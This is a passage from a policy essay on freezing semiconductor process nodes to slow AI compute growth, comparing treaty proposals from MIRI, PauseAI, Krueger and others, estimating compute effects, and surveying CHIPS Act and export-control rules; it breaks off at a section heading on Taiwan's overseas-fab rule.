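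Events have weakened both sides' arguments. China did press ahead, and SMIC's N+3 process now matches the density of TSMC's 7 nm generation, but SMIC relied on machines bought abroad and is still behind the leading edge. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. The nuclear comparison also fits some freezes better than others. A violator would have to invent the next process if the ceiling were at the leading edge, but under a 3 nm ceiling it would only have to repeat what TSMC has already done at 2 nm.

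Gwern conceded from the start that more expensive processors would put poorer countries at a disadvantage, and the essay includes the line "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills." When readers added that better computers help people design drugs and save energy, Gwern called the opportunity costs of slower growth "horrific" and left open whether anyone should want to accept them.

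### The same argument with AI in it

The modern version has the same structure as Gwern's argument: dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, which comes from advanced chips, and only a few huge and costly fabs can make those chips, so governments can regulate the fabs.

There is good evidence that AI has depended on computing power so far. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train the leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. But algorithms have also improved, and a rule for fabs would not affect them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They calculate that sixteen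 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their draft treaty would ban training. If the trend held for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243, and the same processors could train an equally capable model in three days.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing restrictions on algorithm research too. Slower hardware might also slow algorithmic progress without any such rule. Commenters disagreed about this under the announcement of *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Another thought researchers would probably find a learning method so much more efficient that it could run on modest hardware. If the second commenter is right,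 and nobody can rule that out, a node freeze would gain little time.

Computing power doesn't strictly require advanced chips, either. In *Building the Pause Button*, the campaign group PauseAI gives the example of Groq, which designed AI processors made on a 14 nm process. A determined developer might also link up huge numbers of ordinary devices. The usual reply is that scattered, weak chips spend most of their time waiting for data. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading one. He also quotes an estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

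This reply is getting weaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that produced models of similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. This is less of a problem for a node freeze than for a ban on AI chips, because a freeze at 3 nm would let everyone keep buying 3 nm processors. Supporters of a freeze need only show that computing power would grow more slowly without better nodes.

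The argument about fabs has held up. Gwern collected prices for a new fab of $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and a forecast of more than $32 billion for TSMC's "1 nm" fab in 2028. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nm, but only five could at 22/20 nm, and three now remain at the leading edge. Fabs are also hard to hide. Intel's plans for one called for 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and a crane that took about 250 truckloads to deliver, and a working fab can draw 55 to 65 megawatts.

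Gwern thought that the industry would not scatter into small fabs even if regulation made big ones a liability, because centralisation saves too much money. Factories get cheaper and better the more they make, and wages are less than a tenth of the cost of running a modern fab, so a company gains little by moving to a poorer country. If small fabs did appear, their chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which would still serve the regulator's aim. Skilled workers are also scarce. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect this shortage to limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

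All this makes a secret fab run by criminals or hobbyists very unlikely, but it applies much less to a big state that subsidises its own fabs and will accept high prices.

A regulator is also gaining leverage at the fab because chips are becoming the scarcest input to AI computing. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often ran short of electricity for data centres. In 2026 chip production is taking over as the main constraint, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

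The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which infers that governments will regulate fabs from the fact that they could. Governments routinely regulate factories. Alexander compares AI chip plants with the makers of controlled drugs such as Xanax, which have to register and accept inspections, and notes that the chip plants are fewer and belong to bigger companies. A freeze is harder because rival governments would have to keep accepting the limit while their leaders and relative power change, whereas one government can regulate Xanax within its own borders. Friedman makes this objection to a related scheme in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that inspectors can tell whether a state has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in.

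Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which accepts that governments lack the will today. MIRI's *Summary* of their draft argues that the same was true of many policies until a crisis or a surge of public support changed things. That is a reason to have a plan ready, though it gives little reason to expect agreement. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

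### What MIRI's draft would do to a fab

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal that covers chip factories, and the treaty published by If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same notes on chip production. MIRI's draft would let fabs keep making AI chips, but an international technical body would track each chip from fabrication through packaging to a declared data centre. Any fab the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

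The agreement's governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The limit would allow for replacements and modest growth, but would keep countries from building up capacity or stockpiles that would help them race ahead after leaving the agreement. This capacity cap would apply equally to 5 nm and 2 nm chips.

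Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking tools. Members could normally expect approval to sell AI chips to one another, but selling the equipment that makes them would need the consent of the whole council, which would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the machine or leave the agreement. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a fab can produce chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, buy a complete supply chain and then withdraw.

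The draft places no limits on trade between members in equipment for advanced chips that are not for AI, but the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI processors. Finished AI chips are distinguishable by their large amounts of HBM and circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, but the tools can hardly be separated this way, so negotiators would have to decide whether to treat every leading-edge machine as AI equipment.

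The restriction on chipmaking research is the part closest to a node freeze. The reasons given for it concern inspection more than the pace of computing. A new manufacturing method could undo the concentration of chipmaking that makes monitoring feasible, and more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same work, making a secret data centre easier to hide.

Whether this amounts to a freeze would depend on how the technical body classified process development. A ban would stop any fab from legally moving to its next node, while a monitoring requirement would let TSMC carry on to A16. In an emergency, the body's director-general could also move the boundary of restricted research alone, for up to thirty days. That would make it hard for a chipmaker to plan a new node costing tens of billions of dollars.

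Scher and colleagues considered stricter measures. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, governments could ban the manufacture of new AI chips. They would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. Governments could also decommission the supply chain and existing AI chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to react. Scher and colleagues decided against these measures because they think governments can track chips and check their use, and because the chips do useful work.

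### Quotas, licences and dismantling

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose capping the number of high-performance AI chips made worldwide. Governments would agree on which chips count, divide a global quota among the producing countries and license manufacturers to make their share. The precedents they cite include the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's oil production targets. Manufacturers would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would compare the record with what the fab made and shipped. An international register would track EUV machines, chip design software, photomasks, special gases and the machines that bond HBM stacks.

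Like any capacity cap, their plan doesn't restrict the process node, and a quota counted in chips would even give manufacturers an incentive to use the newest process. Regulators could reduce that incentive by counting total performance instead, but BIS has already found performance hard to check at the factory. The proposal would need to be combined with a node freeze to limit both the number of chips and the quality of each.

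PauseAI's page comes from a project with the same "Pause Button" name, and one of its members is among Al Ramiah's co-authors. The page goes through the chokepoints from wafers to HBM and lists fab inspections as a possible way to verify a pause. But its requests to governments concern chips after they leave the fab, and no fab would have to stop anything. PauseAI wants governments to make designers install firmware, the basic software built into a chip, that stops working without a regularly renewed licence. It also wants governments to find existing AI chips and get their owners to install the same firmware. The chokepoints matter to this plan because there are only a few companies for governments to put pressure on.

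In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) proposes an international agreement under which governments would shut down the most advanced fabs and their key suppliers, compensate the companies, and buy back AI chips, perhaps at well above their value. Governments might also monitor former industry workers to make sure that nobody starts again in secret. Krueger presents this as milder than the alternatives. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, he argues, governments may end up monitoring everyone's computers, and they might bomb data centres after a disaster.

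Krueger expects consumers to lose little from undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. That looks optimistic. Ten years ago TSMC's best process in volume production was 16 nm, which fits less than a seventh as many transistors in the same area as N3E. Phone makers could adapt, but their customers would notice the slower processors and shorter battery life.

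| Proposal | New chips from existing lines | Finer processes | Chipmaking tools | Chips already made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node freeze | No limit | Forbidden | Limits on listed tools | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring, with an optional annual cap | Research monitored or banned | Council must approve each sale of AI chip tools | Monitoring at declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Quotas and licences | No limit | International register | Tracking of owners and locations |
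| PauseAI | Compulsory firmware | No limit | No specific request | Location, then firmware |
| Krueger | Advanced fabs close | Development ends | Key suppliers shut down | Buyback and disposal |

All four groups propose combining a node freeze with some control over chips after manufacture, because a factory rule does not affect the millions of AI chips already in data centres.

### Those who would leave the fabs running

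Some people who want strict limits on AI see no need to restrict what fabs make. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and requiring states to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it would not limit what fabs produce.

AI Futures Project goes further. Under Plan A, its recommended policy, the world would keep building AI computing power while governments held back algorithms. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually either the United States or China could stop the chips from running at any time. Alexander likes the plan partly because it would spread power. Ten to fifteen companies might end up with roughly equal AI, and middle-sized countries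 would get a share of the computing power for joining, though there would be less to share if the world had fewer chips.

Controls on use can stop a dangerous training run while letting a hospital go on using AI. They also apply to existing chips, which a node freeze does not affect. But they require more monitoring, because regulators have to know what millions of chips are doing, whereas a factory limit concerns a few dozen buildings. One commenter on *AI 2040* prefers a variant of the plan that lets research on algorithms continue and heavily restricts the supply of computing power. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, but gives no calculation.

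Supporters of a freeze have a harder time answering the objection about economic cost. Alexander expects Plan A's rules to add perhaps a few percent to the price of AI chips, an increase that would soon be offset because the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. That defence works for registration and inspection, but not for a node freeze, which would work by slowing that fall in price. The cost would fall on an industry that is expanding rapidly. According to CNAS, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI.

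Many readers of Astral Codex Ten worried about their own computers. One argued that uranium enrichment is an industrial process consumers have no use for, whereas AI chips are tuned versions of something billions of people own. Another predicted that chipmakers would design a product just below the legal threshold, AI developers would buy it, and regulators would respond by widening the rule until it covered nearly everything. Others replied that lawmakers draw arbitrary lines all the time, and that a threshold with enough margin would not affect home computers.

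A node freeze would avoid the dispute over what counts as an AI chip, but only by imposing on everyone, from the start, some of the loss these readers fear.

Some people doubt that factory policy matters much either way. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if dangerous AI is close, new rules for factories will come too late, and if it is far off, the countries that benefit most from AI will do best. The author later conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter. A node freeze does face the timing problem, since a new process takes years to reach data centres in quantity. Other critics fear a hardware overhang, in which held-back improvements all arrive at once when the freeze ends.

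The American government wants the opposite of a freeze. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made domestic chip manufacturing central to the country's effort to dominate AI, according to Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance*. Trump has reportedly also used tariff threats to get chipmakers such as TSMC to promise more US fabs.

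## How far a freeze would hold down AI computing power

The computing power available to AI is the number of chips in use multiplied by the performance of each one. A node freeze would remove one source of gains in performance per chip but would not limit the number of chips. Both have been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI study found the same growth rate for the leading AI supercomputers. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the number of chips in those supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year, which leaves about 1.6-fold for performance per chip.

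### What a new node adds

Designers can use a new node to make a chip faster or to cut its power use, but they can't get the full gain in both. According to TSMC, N3E is about 20% faster than N5 or uses over 30% less power. The two later steps in the table come from TSMC's description of its 2 nm and A16 processes.

| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
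| N5 to N3E | About 20% more | Over 30% less | 1.6 times (logic) |
| N3E to N2P | 18% more | 36% less | 1.2 times (logic), 1.15 times (whole chip) |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10% more | 15–20% less | Up to 1.10 times (whole chip) |

Multiplied together, the power savings mean A16 should need about 37% of the power N5 needs for the same work, so each watt does 2.7 times as much. TSMC began making 5 nm chips in 2020, and A16 has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. Over those seven years, work per watt rises about 15% a year. Computing power per wafer rises about 11% a year from density alone, or 18% if designers also use the extra speed and accept much hotter chips. The per-wafer figures are probably too high, because whole chips shrink less than their logic does.

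The next full node should bring a similar gain. A14, due in 2028, will be up to 15% faster than N2 or use up to 30% less power, according to TSMC (2025). Refinements within a node bring much less. N2U, a later version of the 2 nm process, is 3–4% faster than N2P or uses 8–10% less power, according to TSMC (2026).

AI chips have improved much faster than 15% a year. Their performance in 16-bit operations has risen by 36% a year, and Epoch AI finds further gains from narrower number formats and from tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

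AI chips can improve substantially without a new node. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, and B300, from 2025, both belong to TSMC's 5 nm generation. In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI gives the H100 a peak of 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and the B300 a peak of 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, almost seven times as many. The B300 has two large dies and the H100 has one, which explains a factor of two. Narrower number formats and new arithmetic circuits explain most of the remaining factor of 3.4. The practical gain is smaller, because some work needs more than four bits and memory bandwidth only roughly doubled.

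Even when NVIDIA moves to a new process node, the node accounts for a small part of the improvement. The company claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. A 30% power saving from the move to 3 nm would account for a factor of 1.4.

Huawei has similar plans, out of necessity. It intends to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950, its current AI chip, and the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20% over that time, so Huawei would have to get the remaining factor of 3.3 from larger dies or more dies in each package. TSMC is also enlarging its packages. This year they can hold 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure, and TSMC plans to raise that multiple to 14 in 2028.

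Older data suggest that process matters more. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and two variables, transistor size and the number of cores, explained nearly all the progress. Smaller transistors also made room for more cores. But most of those chips came out before designers turned to 4-bit arithmetic and packages with several large dies. Both methods have limits, since a number can't have much less than four bits and a package can't keep growing indefinitely. A freeze lasting decades would therefore hold back performance per chip more than the last few years suggest.

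| Cause of growth | Recent or planned change | Under a node freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Process | About 15% a year in work per watt | Stops |
| Die area and packaging | Package area to grow 2.5-fold from 2026 to 2028 | Continues, but uses more wafers |
| Number format | From 8 bits on the H100 to 4 bits on the B300 | Continues, with little left to gain |
| Design, memory and links between chips | Much of Rubin's claimed gain over Blackwell | Continues |
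| Wafers given to AI | From just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 to a projected 86% in 2027 | Continues until AI has nearly all of them |
| New fabs | TSMC's planned 3 nm fab in Tainan | Continues |

Memory and links between chips matter most for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Much of that extra growth would continue under a freeze on logic chips alone.

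### Five frozen years, as an illustration

If new nodes add 15% a year to the computing power of AI chips, the chips sold in the fifth year of a freeze would have about half the computing power they would otherwise have had, because 1.15⁵ is about 2. Doubling the number of wafers used for AI chips would cancel the loss.

If everything else kept growing as it does now, the halving would slow annual growth from 2.5-fold to about 2.2-fold, and sales would reach the level expected in year five without a freeze only about eleven months late. The total stock of chips would be 55% of its level without a freeze, slightly more than half, because it would include chips made before the freeze.

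The delay would be much longer if governments also capped the number of wafers. Suppose the cap held wafer output constant and better chip designs added another 15% a year. Computing power produced per year would then grow by 32% with new nodes and by 15% without them. The frozen industry would need five extra years to make up the same halving. These growth rates are assumptions, but they show that the value of a freeze depends mostly on how fast wafer output grows.

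In 2025, chip designers could easily have found more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm output, but over 90% of the advanced packaging and HBM. Wafers are much scarcer now. According to TechNode (2026), TSMC raised its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. SemiAnalysis calculates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors if it moved a quarter of this year's 3 nm phone wafers to AI. That would add only about 12% to the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2026, and NVIDIA would still have to find memory for the extra processors.

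TSMC can't quickly end the shortage, because it needs to build cleanrooms before it can install more machines. SemiAnalysis expects supply to stay short for about two years. A freeze at 3 nm might tighten supply further at first. Phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI, and a freeze would keep them on 3 nm. TSMC could ease this by refitting its 2 nm lines for 3 nm production.

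A 3 nm ceiling would do little to limit NVIDIA's chips before 2028, though, because NVIDIA is staying on 3 nm until Feynman, the generation due that year on TSMC's A16 process. By then, TSMC's new 3 nm fab in Tainan should also be adding to the supply of wafers.

Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Logic dies make up only 13–14% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, while memory makes up 63%. Doubling the logic silicon for each unit of memory would therefore raise the component cost by about a seventh, plus the cost of some extra packaging. Output can also rise very fast when a supplier has secured its inputs. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU processors, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, mostly by shipping 65% more chips.

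A freeze therefore also needs a cap on capacity if fabs can increase the wafers they make for AI by more than about 15% a year. The number of chips has recently grown at four times that rate. Without a cap, a freeze would restrain computing power only while some other shortage, such as memory, cleanrooms or electricity, kept manufacturers from expanding. Regulators could set the cap in wafers, because a fixed node would limit the number of transistors each wafer could hold.

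### What the substitutes cost

Chinese firms have had to find out how far engineering can make up for not having a better node. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argues in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that the performance of the whole system matters, not the name of the node, but he concedes that multi-patterning is slow and expensive. The economist Liu Gang is more cautious and thinks that clever architecture isn't enough if manufacturing can't keep up (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum*, 2026).

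Huawei compensates mainly by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors, compared with 72 in an NVIDIA rack, and reaches about 300 quadrillion operations per second. It uses nearly four times as much power as comparable NVIDIA systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The next version is due to link 8,192 processors. Huawei can't give every pair of that many processors a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in eight groups of sixteen racks, with 64 processors in each rack. Programmers have to keep most communication between nearby processors, or the distant links become congested and the processors wait for data.

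Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives a better idea of the extra money and electricity needed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 for each. Horinger therefore needs about a third more electricity and costs almost 60% more for the same computing power, which a government that really wants AI could tolerate.

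Some of Huawei's difficulties are unrelated to the process node. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA because it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI cites this case as evidence that Huawei's software is immature. Under a worldwide freeze, American developers would keep NVIDIA's software and have less trouble building large clusters than Huawei has had.

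A chipmaker can also stack logic dies. Huawei's version, LogicFolding, splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face, so that signals take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei reports that the first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. If a fab bonded untested dies in pairs, about half the small pairs would work, but fewer than one in fifty large pairs would. Testing the dies first avoids much of that waste, but the fab still has to make about eight large dies for each good one. Heat is also a problem, since a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and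 an AI chip uses hundreds. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030.

TSMC has better yields, and a freeze that limited the density of each die separately would let it stack dies. Two layers of the 3 nm process used for Rubin would provide about 450 million transistors per mm² of footprint. Epoch AI expects just over 500 million from Feynman if it stacks two layers of A16. Stacking would recover most of the lost density, but it wouldn't save any wafers, because a chip with two layers uses two dies. A cap on wafers would therefore still limit stacking.

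Specialised chips get more out of each transistor by doing fewer things. Epoch AI finds that some custom chips already offer more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's processors, partly because NVIDIA charges a high margin. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes Groq's chips as settling into fast responses and Cerebras' wafer-sized chips into very large systems, while NVIDIA keeps general work. Huawei has similarly split its Ascend 950 into two versions. One has cheaper, slower memory and handles the stage in which a model reads its input, which takes more arithmetic than data movement. The other has faster memory for producing the answer. However, a chip designed for one job may be poorly suited to the next generation of models.

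The last substitute is electricity. With enough power stations and cooling, a developer could run more of the older chips, though a chip on N3E uses about 1.9 times as much power as an A16 chip would for the same logic operations. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A long freeze would probably make power the scarcest input, as it was in 2024 and 2025, and give an advantage to places that can build power stations quickly.

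### Chips already made and better algorithms

A freeze would begin with a very large stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. NVIDIA alone should add another 23 million in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, so the leading developers could multiply their computing power by renting or buying chips that others already own.

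Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One million H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed would do that many in about a week. In the early years of a freeze, limits on AI development would therefore have to come mainly from controls on how people use existing chips.

Algorithms would also keep improving. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the combined effect of algorithms and chip sales is growing about 7.5-fold a year, and a node freeze would reduce that to 6.5-fold. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Nobody knows how long such gains can last.

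A node freeze could slow AI research indirectly, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. In AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which includes this effect, ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as much coding labour makes it only about twice as productive. On these assumptions, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from computing power.

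Under one set of assumptions in the model, AI can take over all of an AI company's coding in 2030. If all growth in computing for training and experiments stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, so progress takes about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because by 2029 AI companies would have far more chips and less left to discover. The next stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, takes sixteen months if growth continues, about four years with the later stop, and over five years with the earlier one.

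Other guesses are lower. One is that ending all processor production would make progress take 1.3 to 3 times as long. The model's large numbers are also based on the assumption that growth in computing stops completely, which a node freeze would not achieve. Under the model's own rule, halving the computing available for experiments reduces research effort to about 76% of what it would have been. After five years of a freeze, algorithmic research would therefore be roughly a quarter slower, and only if nobody had made up the loss with more wafers.

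### The hardware overhang objection

Computing power that builds up unused during a pause, called a hardware overhang, could cause a sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ends and developers start using it. Critics of pauses consider such a jump more dangerous than steady progress because governments and safety researchers would have less time to react.

The objection is strongest against a pause on training that lets chip production continue. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, annual sales of computing power would be about 98 times their starting level at the end of a five-year pause. A node freeze would roughly halve that, to about 49 times, but keeping this kind of overhang small would take a capacity cap. PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally* argues similarly that a pause may have to last many years and that better hardware will make a forbidden model easier to build,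 so governments should at some point stop hardware from becoming more capable.

A node freeze could still create its own overhang if chipmakers kept developing processes on paper and rushed them into production afterwards. Starting production would take time. When TSMC announced A14 in April 2025, yields were already ahead of schedule, but it planned to start production in 2028. After a freeze, fabs would have to install tools, run test wafers and raise yields, and the first new chips would join a much larger stock of old ones. In the illustration, the process gain waiting after five years would be about twofold, a gain the industry currently gets from all sources in nine months.

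This reply is weaker if the freeze has a known end date. Chipmakers could build cleanrooms, order machines and complete their designs in advance, and if the freeze still allowed pilot production, they could start full production almost immediately after it ended. Banning test wafers and allowing one new node at a time would make the change more gradual, but a planned schedule would not help if the treaty collapsed without warning.

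Better algorithms could produce a larger jump than a better fabrication process. On the trend that Scher and colleagues use, algorithmic progress would make existing chips 243 times as useful over five years. If a treaty had also kept developers from using those algorithms in large training runs, ending the treaty would give them both that gain and the twofold gain from better chips.

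## Existing rules that tie a factory to a process generation

Governments already limit what some fabs may build, install or ship, and several of these limits depend on the process generation. These limits show how officials word such rules and what they can threaten a company with for breaking them, but none stops a company from developing its next process at home.

| Rule | Firms covered | What it limits | Main check | Main penalty |
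|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act guardrails | Firms that take US fab subsidies | Capacity in China, with looser limits for old chips | Advance notice of expansions | Repayment of the whole subsidy |
| Licences for foreign-owned fabs in China | Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and their suppliers | Tools and parts entering the fab | US approval of what goes in | No more tools or parts |
| Taiwan's overseas rule | TSMC | Process generation used abroad | Government review of large investments | Refusal or cancellation of the investment |
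| US foundry rule | Contract chipmakers and packaging firms | Exports of logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer | Approved lists, transistor counts, reports | A licence requirement, backed by export penalties |

### The CHIPS Act guardrails

The CHIPS Act provides $39 billion to subsidise chipmaking in the United States. A company that takes the money must sign an agreement limiting what it does in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The terms are in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

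For ten years from the award date, the company and its corporate group may not make a significant deal that materially expands their chipmaking capacity in those countries. For an existing fab, a material expansion means adding a cleanroom, production line or other space that raises capacity by more than 5% over the figure in the agreement. The 5% limit covers the whole decade, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The September 2023 definition mentioned only existing fabs, so NIST amended it that December to make clear that building a new fab also counts.

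The rules are looser for older chips. An existing fab that makes legacy chips, which for logic means the 28 nm generation or older, can expand by up to 10%. A company can also build a new legacy fab if at least 85% of its output, by value, goes into final products used in the host country. Chipmakers objected that they sell through chains of distributors and often don't know where their chips end up, and NIST replied that chipmakers could develop ways to find out.

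These limits are measured in wafers. A fab that can start 100,000 wafers a month has a capacity of 1.2 million a year, so the 5% limit lets it add space for 60,000 more a year. According to NIST's analysis of the rule, companies may upgrade their existing lines, within the export controls, if overall capacity does not rise. By Stratechery's density figures, moving from 16 nm to 7 nm would put about three times as many transistors on each wafer without using any of the 5%. The guardrails therefore cap capacity, with exceptions based on the process node, and limiting the node itself depends on export controls.

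NIST's first draft also counted new equipment as expansion. Chipmakers pointed out that fabs replace machines all the time and gain a little output each time. NIST agreed to count only added space, because cleanroom area does not fluctuate as wafer starts do and is much easier to monitor. Read literally, however, the final text lets a fab raise its output by more than 5% by installing faster machines in its existing cleanroom.

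Two commenters asked NIST to treat every planar process derived from 28 nm as legacy. NIST refused, because a company could then improve its 28 nm process and expand production on the new version. SMIC's progress from N+2 to N+3 within its "7 nm" generation shows how much a process could improve under such a loophole.

A company must report any planned deal that might expand capacity, even if it thinks an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice, which gives the fab's current and planned node and capacity. The Commerce Department then has 90 days to reach an initial finding. The company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department has another 60 to decide. If the department rules against the deal, the company has 45 days to certify that the deal has been dropped. A company that goes ahead anyway must repay its entire subsidy, though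 the department can waive repayment if the company accepts and follows an agreement to reduce the security risk. Repayment is compulsory if the company knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with a Chinese firm, or licenses such technology to one, unless the work was already under way when the rule came out.

NIST planned very little monitoring. It assumed that companies would send at most ten notices a year, which would cost about $110,000 to review. It also reasoned that the trade press would notice an expansion, because new capacity needs expensive equipment and takes several years to bring into operation. This reasoning is convincing for a new building but much less so for a new process inside an existing one.

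NIST expected few violations, if any, and its guidance as updated in October 2025 still offers no exemptions. Neither fact is strong evidence that the rule works. NIST estimated that the rule would affect fewer than ten firms, and export controls already block many of the upgrades those firms might want. The rule took effect in November 2023, so even the earliest ten-year terms have about seven years left.

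### Licences for Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. All of these fabs use American machines. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in 2022, it exempted the Korean companies, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. The exemption later became "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers ship approved items to a named site without a separate licence.

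BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew validated end-user status from the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix and from a former Intel fab in Dalian, effective 31 December 2025. SK Hynix had bought the Dalian fab earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. TSMC's Nanjing fab lost its status on the same date.

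The regulation only deletes three names from a list and sets no limit on process node, memory layers or wafer output. The freeze comes from a policy that the Commerce Department announced alongside it. The department would license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but did not intend to license extra capacity or better technology. Licensing officers therefore decide what counts as an upgrade. This will sometimes be hard, because replacing a worn-out etching machine is both maintenance and an upgrade if its maker now sells only a better model.

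BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, or nearly one a day for each of the three sites. It allows about half an hour of paperwork for each application, so the main burden on a fab would be the wait for an answer. In *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*, the Korea Herald's Jie (2025) reported fears that production would suffer. According to press reports, Washington gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC annual licences for 2026 around the turn of the year, so their suppliers did not have to apply for every shipment.

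This arrangement gives American officials unusually good information about a foreign fab. They can compare what the fab requests with what it would need to keep running its current process, and they can refuse the next licence if the fab breaks the terms. Outsiders can't make the same comparison, because American law generally keeps licence applications and terms confidential.

The restriction on upgrades has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it will hold. The earlier permission had no end date, and companies planned around it until Washington withdrew it. An annual licence gives them even less certainty. A flash memory fab that cannot add layers will probably become uncompetitive within a few years, so a long freeze could amount to closing it slowly.

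### Taiwan's rule on overseas fabs

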